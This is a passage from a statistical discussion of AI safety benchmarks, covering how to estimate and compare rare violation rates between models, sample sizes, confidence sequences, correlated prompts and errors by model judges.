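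The rates also depend on how the prompts were chosen. Only prompts that had led at least two of 12 systems to give an unsafe answer were kept. These were ranked by how many systems had answered safely, and two reviewers chose from the top 75 in each category. The resulting rates describe prompts that most systems handle safely but some don't, so they don't estimate the violation rate for all prompts about a given hazard.

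AILuminate would lose its precision if models became much safer. With the rates in the running example, 12,000 outputs per model would contain about 24 violations from model 1 and six from model 2, so the typical error of the overall ratio would be 46%. Within a single category, model 2 would have a 61% chance of producing no violations.

A system whose true violation rate is above the 0.1% limit for Excellent can still earn that grade by chance. The overall grade allows at most 12 violations in 12,000 outputs, and a system with a true rate of 0.15% would meet that limit in about 9% of runs. Within a category, the grade allows at most one violation in 1,000 outputs, and a system with a true rate of 0.3% would meet that limit in about 20% of runs. In the October benchmark, a single violation in 264 outputs is a rate of 0.38%, so Excellent requires no violations. A system with a true rate of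 1% has about a 7% chance of producing none.

### Differences and ratios in the same data

Maple and colleagues also measured violation rates after altering the prompts to get past the systems' safeguards. The overall rate rose from 11.08% to 18.65%. They report this change as a difference of 7.57 percentage points, which they call the Resilience Gap.

A difference in percentage points does not show how large the relative change is. The violation rate rose by about 9.6 points for both Child Sexual Exploitation and Sex-Related Crimes, but it rose 2.8-fold in the first category and 2.3-fold in the second. For Violent Crimes, the rate rose from 1.56% to 16.67%, a factor of 10.7.

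However, the difference is much easier to estimate than the ratio. The ratio of 10.7 has only three violations in its denominator, and it would have been 16 with two or 8 with four. One violation more or less changes the difference by only half a percentage point. The difference is therefore a sensible headline figure for samples this small, even though readers can learn little from it about how many times more often one system fails than the other.

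### A system near a grade boundary

Suppose an evaluator grades a system on 264 prompts. The system's true violation rate is 13.75% and the reference's is 11%, so the true ratio is 1.25 and the correct grade is Good. On average, the system produces about 36 violations and the reference about 29. If they instead produce 40 and 26, the observed ratio is 1.54 and the grade falls to Fair, even though both counts are less than one standard deviation from their averages.

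Under a normal approximation, the measured ratio exceeds the boundary of 1.5 in about 22% of runs. The ratio's typical error is 23%, and the boundary is 0.182 above the true ratio on the log scale, or about 0.78 standard errors.

Lowering that chance to 5% requires a typical error of about 11%. The evaluator would need about 161 violations from the system and 129 from the reference, which takes about 1,170 outputs from each. AILuminate's 12,000 prompts would make the wrong grade extremely unlikely.

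This calculation uses the true rates. An evaluator who doesn't know them could use Mendo's paired estimator with a target error of 0.0123 and would need about 1,360 outputs per model on average. Violations are common here, so the estimator is somewhat less efficient than in the running example.

The required number of violations rises steeply as the true ratio approaches a boundary. If the ratio were 1.4 instead of 1.25, the evaluator would need about 1,190 violations from the system and 850 from the reference, or 7,700 outputs from each. If it were exactly at the boundary of 1.5, about half of runs would give each grade, however large the sample. An evaluator can publish the estimated ratio and its error along with the grade so that such a case doesn't appear settled.

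### Rates in developers' reports

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that responsible-AI benchmarking is increasing but not keeping up with AI progress and deployment. Developers also run their own safety tests and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models.

OpenAI's *GPT-4.5 System Card* compares GPT-4.5 with GPT-4o and o1 on a measure called "not_unsafe", the share of outputs that don't break OpenAI's policy. The violation rate is one minus this share. One test draws on a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations and uses the 200 in each category that a moderation model rated most problematic.

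When safety scores are near 1, a large ratio between violation rates appears as a small difference in scores. If two models scored 0.98 and 0.99 on 200 conversations each, the first would have twice the violation rate of the second, though their scores would differ by only 0.01. That ratio would be based on four violations for the first model and two for the second, so its typical error would be at least 86%. To reduce the typical error to 20%, the evaluator would need about 3,700 conversations per model.

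Comparing two models takes far fewer outputs when violation rates are higher. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026), a Chinese-language safety benchmark, reports unsafe-answer rates of 28.43% for Moonshot's Kimi-K2.5 and 11.06% for Alibaba's Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, a ratio of 2.57. To estimate this ratio with a typical error of 20%, an evaluator needs about 264 outputs per model and would expect about 75 violations from Kimi and 29 from Qwen. A typical error of 10% requires about 1,060 outputs per model.

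When the paper counts only violations that give highly actionable help, the rates are 18.55% and 4.24%, and the ratio rises to 4.4. Estimating this ratio to within 20% takes about 670 outputs per model, two and a half times as many as before. A stricter definition makes violations rarer, so the evaluator needs more outputs to compare the models with the same precision.

### Intervals that remain valid whenever sampling stops

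All the benchmarks above use a number of prompts chosen beforehand. Ordinary confidence intervals become unreliable if an evaluator, hoping to generate fewer outputs, instead checks the results as they arrive and stops when they seem clear. A 95% interval computed once, at a planned sample size, has a 5% chance of missing the true value. If the evaluator computes an interval at each of ten evenly spaced points, the chance that at least one of them misses it is about 19%.

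A confidence sequence solves this problem. It gives an interval after every output, and the probability that all of the intervals contain the true value is at least 95%. The evaluator can therefore stop at any time, for any reason, and report the latest interval.

One way to construct a confidence sequence is to bet against every possible violation rate. For each candidate rate, an imaginary bettor starts with $1 and makes bets that would be fair if the candidate were correct. By Ville's inequality, a bettor making fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The interval at any moment consists of the candidates whose bettors have never reached $20, so the true rate has at most a 5% chance of ever being excluded.

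For example, if the candidate rate is 1% and the bettor thinks the true rate is 0.5%, each harmless output multiplies the bettor's money by 0.995/0.99, or about 1.005, and each violation halves it. If the true rate is 1%, the average multiplier is 1, so the bet is fair. After 595 harmless outputs in a row, the bettor reaches $20 and the evaluator can rule out 1%. A bettor who bets everything on no violations needs only 299 harmless outputs but loses all the money at the first violation.

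*Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) uses bets of this kind to estimate the share of a fixed set of questions that a new model answers correctly. The method uses earlier models' results to predict which questions will be most informative, and stops when the interval is narrow enough. In synthetic tests with 500 questions, no way of choosing questions was always best, and random choice was competitive. The target widths in one set of tests ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points, which is far too wide for comparing rates of rare violations.

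*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a confidence sequence to decide whether the violation rate for a given prompt is below a chosen limit. Sampling stops once the whole interval is above or below the limit. The intervals are based on the Hoeffding inequality, which is as inefficient here as it is for fixed samples. When violations are rare, the construction of the sequence greatly affects how many outputs the evaluator needs. With a limit of 0.1%, this method would need more than 1.8 million outputs even if none were violations, whereas the exact calculation for a sample with no violations requires about 3,000.

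### Sequential tests of language models

The betting method can also compare two models directly. Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, give each prompt to a model and to its modified version, and score both answers for a behaviour such as toxicity. A small neural network learns from earlier answers how the two sets of scores differ and bets that the difference will continue. If the bettor's money reaches $20, the auditor concludes that the behaviour has changed. The auditor can set a tolerance so that small changes don't trigger the test.

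Richter and colleagues removed the safety training from three open models and tested ten altered versions of each. For Llama 3 8B, they detected even the versions closest to the original in almost 80% of runs, using up to 2,000 prompts per run. They detected larger changes with a few hundred prompts. The false alarm rate on unchanged models stayed below 5%.

The test detects a difference in the whole distribution of scores, which takes much less data than measuring the ratio of two rare-event rates. It doesn't estimate how much the violation rate changed. An auditor could use it to check whether an update has altered a model, and then estimate the rate ratio separately.

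In *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Longjohn, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the evaluator estimates the probability that the model will refuse each prompt and updates these estimates after every output. The evaluator then repeats the prompt that should most reduce the uncertainty in a summary figure, such as the number of prompts that the model refuses more than 95% of the time.

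Longjohn and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o mini with 100 harmful requests. With randomness switched off, the model refused 98 of them. After 50 random outputs per request, the most likely number of requests with a refusal rate above 95% was 94. Choosing adaptively which request to sample next gave no significant advantage over taking them in turn, because most requests behaved alike. Adaptive sampling did help in a second experiment, which measured how often a judge preferred one model's answers to another's. Both experiments fixed the total number of outputs at an average of 50 per prompt, so the method doesn't guarantee any particular precision.

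Sequential methods can save far more when the evaluator only has to make a decision. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (2026) uses saved results for 395 models on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, to determine which models are in the top three. This took only 6.2% of the full evaluation for all 395 models, because most were clearly not contenders. For the 20 highest-scoring models alone, it took 31%.

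With a confidence sequence for θ, the ratio of the system's violation rate to the reference's, a benchmark evaluator could stop sampling once the whole interval was inside one grade band. If both had violation rates of 11%, a rough calculation suggests that about 900 outputs from each would be enough to confirm a grade of Good. If θ were 1.4, it would take over 25,000 outputs from each, more than twice AILuminate's full set.

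### Stopping at a promised precision

A confidence sequence gives a valid interval whenever the evaluator stops, but that interval may be wide. Mendo's rules guarantee the precision but require the evaluator to keep sampling until the stopping condition is met.

No published AI evaluation appears to have used a stopping rule that guarantees relative precision for a ratio of violation rates. One likely reason is that most benchmarks have a fixed set of prompts, while such a rule needs an unlimited supply of outputs. MLCommons holds reserve prompts for AILuminate, but it uses them to replace official prompts and to check whether developers have tuned their models to the test.

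An evaluator could combine the two approaches by continuing a confidence sequence for θ until its upper limit is at most 1.5 times its lower limit. If the final interval runs from 3.30 to 4.95, the evaluator reports 3.96, which is 20% above the lower limit and 20% below the upper one. The estimate is then within 20% of the true ratio whenever the interval contains that ratio, which happens with at least 95% probability at every pair of positive rates. The rule therefore meets the probability form of the promise.

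Each of Mendo's records is a toss of a coin with odds θ, so the records provide the data for such a sequence. In the running example, the rule would take roughly 560,000 outputs per model, about twice what the two-stage rule needs under a normal approximation but less than half of what the two-stage rule needs under Chebyshev's inequality. The evaluator could also stop early and still report a valid, though wider, interval.

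## What dependent outputs and imperfect judges do to the guarantee

Mendo's proofs assume that each output of a model is a violation with the same probability, independently of the others, and that the judge labels every output correctly. An evaluator can make the first assumption true by choosing prompts at random. The second is rarely true, and when violations are uncommon, even a judge that is right 99.9% of the time can halve the reported ratio.

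### Several outputs from one prompt

Evaluators often send each prompt to a model several times. If one output from a prompt is harmful, the others are more likely to be harmful too, because some prompts get harmful answers far more often than others. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful prompts to four open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, using 20 combinations of randomness setting and random seed for each prompt. Depending on the model, 72% to 82% of the prompts got the same label all 20 times. Requests for copyrighted material had the highest compliance rate of any category, at 45.9%. In the test by Longjohn and colleagues, there was at least one harmful request that GPT-4o mini almost never refused.

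The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this tendency. It is the share of the variance in the yes/no labels that comes from differences between prompts. When violations are rare, ρ is roughly the chance that a second output violates, given that the first output from the same prompt did. With m outputs per prompt, each violation therefore comes with about (m−1)ρ others from the same prompt, which add little information. The variance of the estimated rate is larger than for independent outputs by a factor of about

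1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits this "design effect" to the survey statistician Leslie Kish.

With 10 outputs per prompt and ρ = 0.3, the factor is 3.7. In the running example (p1 = 0.2%, p2 = 0.05%), after a typical pilot, the evaluator samples until model 1 has produced 129 violations and model 2 has produced 32. These carry about as much information as 35 and 9 independent violations, so the typical error is about 38% instead of the guaranteed 20%. A single vulnerable prompt could also account for all five violations in model 1's pilot.

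The evaluator could compensate by dividing the target error by 3.7, from 0.04 to about 0.011. A fixed-size design would then need 3.7 times as many outputs. The two-stage rule would need a little over three times as many, because its pilot grows more slowly than its second stage. But this correction requires knowing ρ, and the guarantee fails if ρ is higher than the evaluator assumed.

Measured values of ρ vary widely. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, gave 16 models 99 programming problems and ran each problem five times under each of two prompts. The median ρ was 0.74, and confidence intervals that treated all runs as independent were about half as wide as they should have been for generalising to new problems. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention, found ρ = 0.26. With 20 outputs per prompt, its 2,400 outputs carried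 as much information as 407 independent ones. Neither study measured harmful outputs, so 0.3 is only a plausible value for violations.

With many outputs per prompt, even a moderate ρ greatly increases the error of the estimated ratio. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) reports harmful-output rates of 5.36% for Gemma 3N E4B and 1.26% for GPT-OSS 20B, a ratio of 4.25, based on 100 outputs for each of 90 prompts. If all 9,000 outputs per model were independent, the typical error of this ratio would be about 10%. With ρ = 0.3, it would be about 57%, unless the two models fail on the same prompts. The paper treats independence as a practical approximation and warns that its uncertainty estimates may be too optimistic as a result.

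### A fresh prompt for every output

The evaluator can remove this dependence by drawing a new prompt at random for every output. The outputs are then independent, and each is a violation with probability p, the model's average violation rate over all the prompts, so Mendo's guarantee holds exactly.

The guarantee holds even if the prompts come from a finite list and some are drawn more than once, as long as every draw is from the whole list. AILuminate's 12,000 prompts could therefore supply as many independent outputs as a stopping rule needs.

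However, the guarantee then covers only the ratio for that list. Suppose the list is itself a sample from a much larger population of prompts, with the rates in the running example and ρ = 0.3 for both models. Even with unlimited outputs, sampling only 12,000 prompts leaves each model's estimated rate with a relative variance of about ρ/(12,000p), which is 0.0125 for model 1 and 0.05 for model 2. If the models fail on unrelated prompts, the ratio has a typical error of 25%. An evaluator who wants to describe the larger population therefore needs new prompts rather than more outputs from the old ones.

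When new prompts are free, one output per prompt gives the most precision for a given number of outputs. When they are expensive, repeating them can be worthwhile. If a new prompt costs k times as much as an output, the formula that Zhou and colleagues give for the best number of outputs per prompt is equivalent to

√(k(1−ρ)/ρ).

With ρ = 0.3 and k = 10, this is about five. The evaluator gets more precision for the money but gives up the exact guarantee.

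Outputs can be dependent even when the prompts are random. Zhou and colleagues point out that a provider may store and reuse answers, or that the service may change during the evaluation. A change in the service is a more serious problem for an evaluation whose stopping rule keeps it running for months than for a benchmark that takes an afternoon.

### The same prompts for both models

Benchmarks usually send the same prompts to both models, so the errors of the two estimated rates are correlated. If V1 and V2 are the relative variances of the two rates and C is their relative covariance, the relative variance of the ratio is approximately

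V1 + V2 − 2C.

*Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (Latif, Dailey and colleagues, 2026) gives the corresponding formula for the difference between two rates and notes that the covariance is positive when the same prompts are hard for both models.

Suppose only one prompt in 200 can produce a violation. On those prompts, model 1 produces a violation 40% of the time and model 2 10% of the time, which gives the rates in the running example. The table shows the typical error of the ratio with 62,500 outputs per model.

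| Outputs per prompt | Prompts | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Different for each model | 20% |
| 10 | Different for each model | 31% |
| 1 | Same for both | 18% |
| 10 | Same for both | 18% |

When both models get the same prompts, a sample that happens to contain too many vulnerable prompts raises both estimated rates by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio. It cancels completely here because model 1 violates four times as often as model 2 on every vulnerable prompt. If the two models had different vulnerable prompts, sharing prompts would not help, and the error with 10 outputs per prompt would be 31% again.

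The experiment by Latif and colleagues shows a similar benefit. They compared the small reasoning model VibeThinker-3B with retrained versions of it, using 200 prompts and eight outputs per prompt. The original violated in 15.44% of outputs and one retrained version in 15.25%. They resampled whole prompts to calculate a 95% interval for the difference, which ran from −1.9 to +1.6 percentage points. This implies a standard error of about 0.9 points, whereas 1,600 independent outputs from each model would give about 1.3. The benefit is likely to be smaller in most comparisons, because two versions of one model probably share more weaknesses than two unrelated models do.

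Mendo's proofs require the two models' outputs to be independent, so they don't cover shared prompts. Sharing prompts also changes the quantity estimated by the odds-ratio variant of the paired estimator, which uses only the pairs in which exactly one model violates. In the example above, model 1 violates alone in 0.18% of pairs and model 2 in 0.03%, so the estimate converges to 6, the odds ratio on only the vulnerable prompts, instead of 4. An evaluator who wants the exact guarantee should draw separate random prompts for each model, although shared prompts are often better for a fixed-size benchmark.

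### False alarms and misses

A judge can flag a harmless output (a false alarm) or fail to flag a violation (a miss). If the judge flags a share h of the violations and a share f of the harmless outputs, the rate that the evaluator observes is

hp + f(1 − p).

Suppose the judge catches every violation but also flags 0.1% of harmless outputs. In the running example, the observed rates are then about 0.3% and 0.15% instead of 0.2% and 0.05%, and the ratio is 2 instead of 4. A larger sample doesn't correct this error, because the stopping rule guarantees precision only for the ratio of the observed rates.

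| False-alarm rate | Observed rates, model 1 and model 2 | Reported ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20% and 0.05% | 4.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.21% and 0.06% | 3.5 |
| 0.1% | 0.30% and 0.15% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 1.20% and 1.05% | 1.1 |

Model judges disagree far too often for all of them to have false-alarm rates near 0.1%. Larsen had two models label the same outputs as refusal, partial compliance or full compliance, and the models agreed on 89.1% of them. When Latif and colleagues gave three judges the same set of outputs, Claude Haiku labelled about 23% unsafe, a GPT model 16% and Claude Opus 11%.

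The choice of judge can even reverse a comparison. The next table shows the unsafe rates that Latif and colleagues report for the base version of the open model OLMo 3 and one version its developers trained further with reinforcement learning.

| Judge | Trained version | Base model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 67% | 50% | 1.34 |
| GPT | 31% | 33% | 0.94 |
| Opus | 21% | 28% | 0.75 |

This case was unusual, since the judges' overall rankings of the model versions correlated at 0.95 to 0.98, but a ranking can be correct even when the ratios are badly wrong.

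Asking the same judge several times does not solve the problem, because a judge that misreads an output once will usually misread it again. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found that ten ratings of one item by the same model were worth between one and two independent ratings.

Some disagreement comes from differing definitions of a violation rather than from mistakes. Broadwater's ratio of 4.25 counts only harmful outputs. Including answers that neither give direct harmful instructions nor explicitly refuse raises the ratio to 11.4, because Gemma often gives such answers and GPT-OSS rarely does. Adding incoherent outputs, which only GPT-OSS produced, lowers it to 2.5. All three ratios come from the same 18,000 outputs, so a promise of 20% precision means little unless the evaluator also states the definition.

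### Errors that affect both models

*AILuminate*, the paper on MLCommons's benchmark, names the judge as the largest source of error its developers have observed. They designed the judge to miss as few violations as possible, so it raises many false alarms. They argue that the effect on grades is much smaller, because the reference system's score has "the same bias".

This argument is correct for misses. If the judge misses 20% of both systems' violations and raises no false alarms, both measured rates fall by 20% and their ratio doesn't change.

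Equal false-alarm rates do not cancel, because they add nearly the same amount to both rates and so pull the ratio towards 1. With equal error rates for both systems,

reported ratio − 1 = (θ − 1) × (h − f)p2 / (observed rate of model 2).

The last factor is at most 1. If the judge catches every violation, this factor is roughly the share of model 2's flagged outputs that really are violations.

AILuminate's reference system has an observed rate of 11.1% for hate. Suppose the judge catches every violation and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. The factor is then 0.55, so the reported ratio is 0.55 times as far from 1 as the true ratio. A system with a true ratio of 3.2 gets a reported ratio of 2.2 and is graded Fair instead of Poor. A true ratio of 1.7 becomes 1.4, which raises the grade from Fair to Good, and a true ratio of 0.4 becomes 0.67, which lowers it from Very Good to Good. Comparing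 systems with the reference therefore only partly protects the grades from the judge's errors, which push them towards the middle.

It doesn't protect the top grade, Excellent, because that grade depends only on the system's own observed rate. With a false-alarm rate of 5%, a system that never produced a violation would have about 600 outputs flagged, 50 times the limit for Excellent.

The argument also depends on the judge making errors at the same rate for both models. Latif and colleagues found that Haiku was often the only judge to flag borderline explanations and long discussions of harmful topics. A model that explains its refusals at length could therefore trigger more false alarms than one that refuses in a sentence. Even small differences in the false-alarm rate matter when violations are rare. If the rate were 0.05% for model 1 and 0.25% for model 2, the reported ratio in the running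 example would be 0.83, and the more harmful model would look safer.

### Correcting the observed rates

If the evaluator knows h and f, they can solve the formula for the observed rate to get

p = (observed rate − f) / (h − f).

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on screening tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to model judges. It estimates h and f from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that people have also labelled, and gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from both the calibration set and the main sample. Like Stein's method, it collects the human labels in two stages. A pilot of about ten outputs of each true type gives rough error rates, which determine how many more of each type people should label.

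The correction removes the bias but makes the estimate less precise. In the running example, the judge has a known false-alarm rate of 0.1% and no misses, so the evaluator subtracts about 0.1% from model 2's observed rate of 0.15%. This leaves the absolute error unchanged but cuts the rate to a third, so the relative error triples. With 62,500 outputs per model, the typical error of the corrected ratio is about 33%, compared with 20% for a perfect judge. Reducing it to 20% requires about 169,000 outputs per model.

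The guarantee also no longer holds at every rate. If model 2 never violated, false alarms alone would produce 32 flagged outputs after about 32,000 outputs on average, and the evaluator would stop there with no information about how rare violations were. False alarms therefore have almost the same effect as a cap on the sample size.

In practice, the evaluator doesn't know the false-alarm rate f and has to estimate it from human labels. An error of 0.005 percentage points in f changes model 2's corrected rate by 10%, and estimating a false-alarm rate of 0.1% that precisely takes about 400,000 harmless outputs with human labels. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide. With 200 harmless outputs and a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, there is an 82% chance of seeing no false alarms.

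Using one calibration set for both models saves labels but can make the comparison worse. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested this on exam questions with known answers. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The judge, Mistral Large, was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma. Its h − f, calculated here for correct answers, was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma.

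| Method | Estimated advantage of Gemma (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's labels without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate calibration | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate calibration | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Correcting with shared error rates more than doubled the estimate's error, and the interval excluded the true value. Correcting with separate error rates gave an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ starts from the average of the human labels and refines it with the judge's labels on many more outputs. Of the four methods, only PPI++ found the right direction with confidence, but it overstated the difference threefold. Fiedler recommends reporting h − f for each model, with confidence intervals, and making weaker claims when h − f is low or differs between models.

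PPI++ is less useful for rare violations, because it relies on a random sample of human-labelled outputs from each model, and even 1,000 outputs from model 2 will usually contain no violations.

### Having people check the flagged outputs

When violations are rare, the judge flags few outputs, so people can check all of them. In the running example, the two-stage rule needs about 82,500 outputs per model, and a judge with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% flags about 250 from model 1 and 120 from model 2. People label about 370 outputs instead of 165,000. The evaluator counts only the confirmed violations and applies the stopping rule to that count.

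If the people make no mistakes, this removes every false alarm. Each output is then a confirmed violation with probability hp, and Mendo's guarantee applies to the ratio of the confirmed rates,

h1p1 / (h2p2),

where h1 and h2 are the shares of each model's violations that the judge catches. If the two shares are equal, this is exactly θ. With both at 90%, the evaluator only needs about 11% more outputs. If they differ, the estimate is off by the factor h1/h2, however many outputs the evaluator collects. A judge that catches 90% of model 1's violations but only 60% of model 2's turns a ratio of 4 into 6.

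The best judge for this purpose rarely misses a violation, even if it raises many false alarms. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, people in the running example would have to check about 1,850 outputs, which is still feasible. AILuminate's judge is designed this way, but according to *AILuminate*, people rate only a small percentage of the responses, to verify the judge's accuracy, so false alarms in the rest stay in the scores.

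Misses are harder to measure. If the judge catches 90% of model 2's violations, only about one in 20,000 of model 2's unflagged outputs is a violation, so checking them at random would find too few to be useful. The evaluator can instead run a second judge of a different design over the same outputs and have people check what it flags. If the second judge finds 32 real violations from model 2 and the first had flagged 29 of them, the first judge catches an estimated 91% of model 2's violations. The standard error is about 5 percentage points, which is small enough for a relative precision target of 20%. The method assumes that the two judges don't tend to miss the same violations. If they do, the estimate is too high, because violations that both judges miss are never counted.

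Judges can also leave outputs unlabelled. In one of the tests by Latif and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes declined to score content about chemical or biological weapons, and the researchers excluded those outputs. If one model produces more such content than the other, excluding it biases the ratio just as unequal miss rates do. The evaluator can avoid this by sending every unlabelled output to a person, along with the flagged ones.
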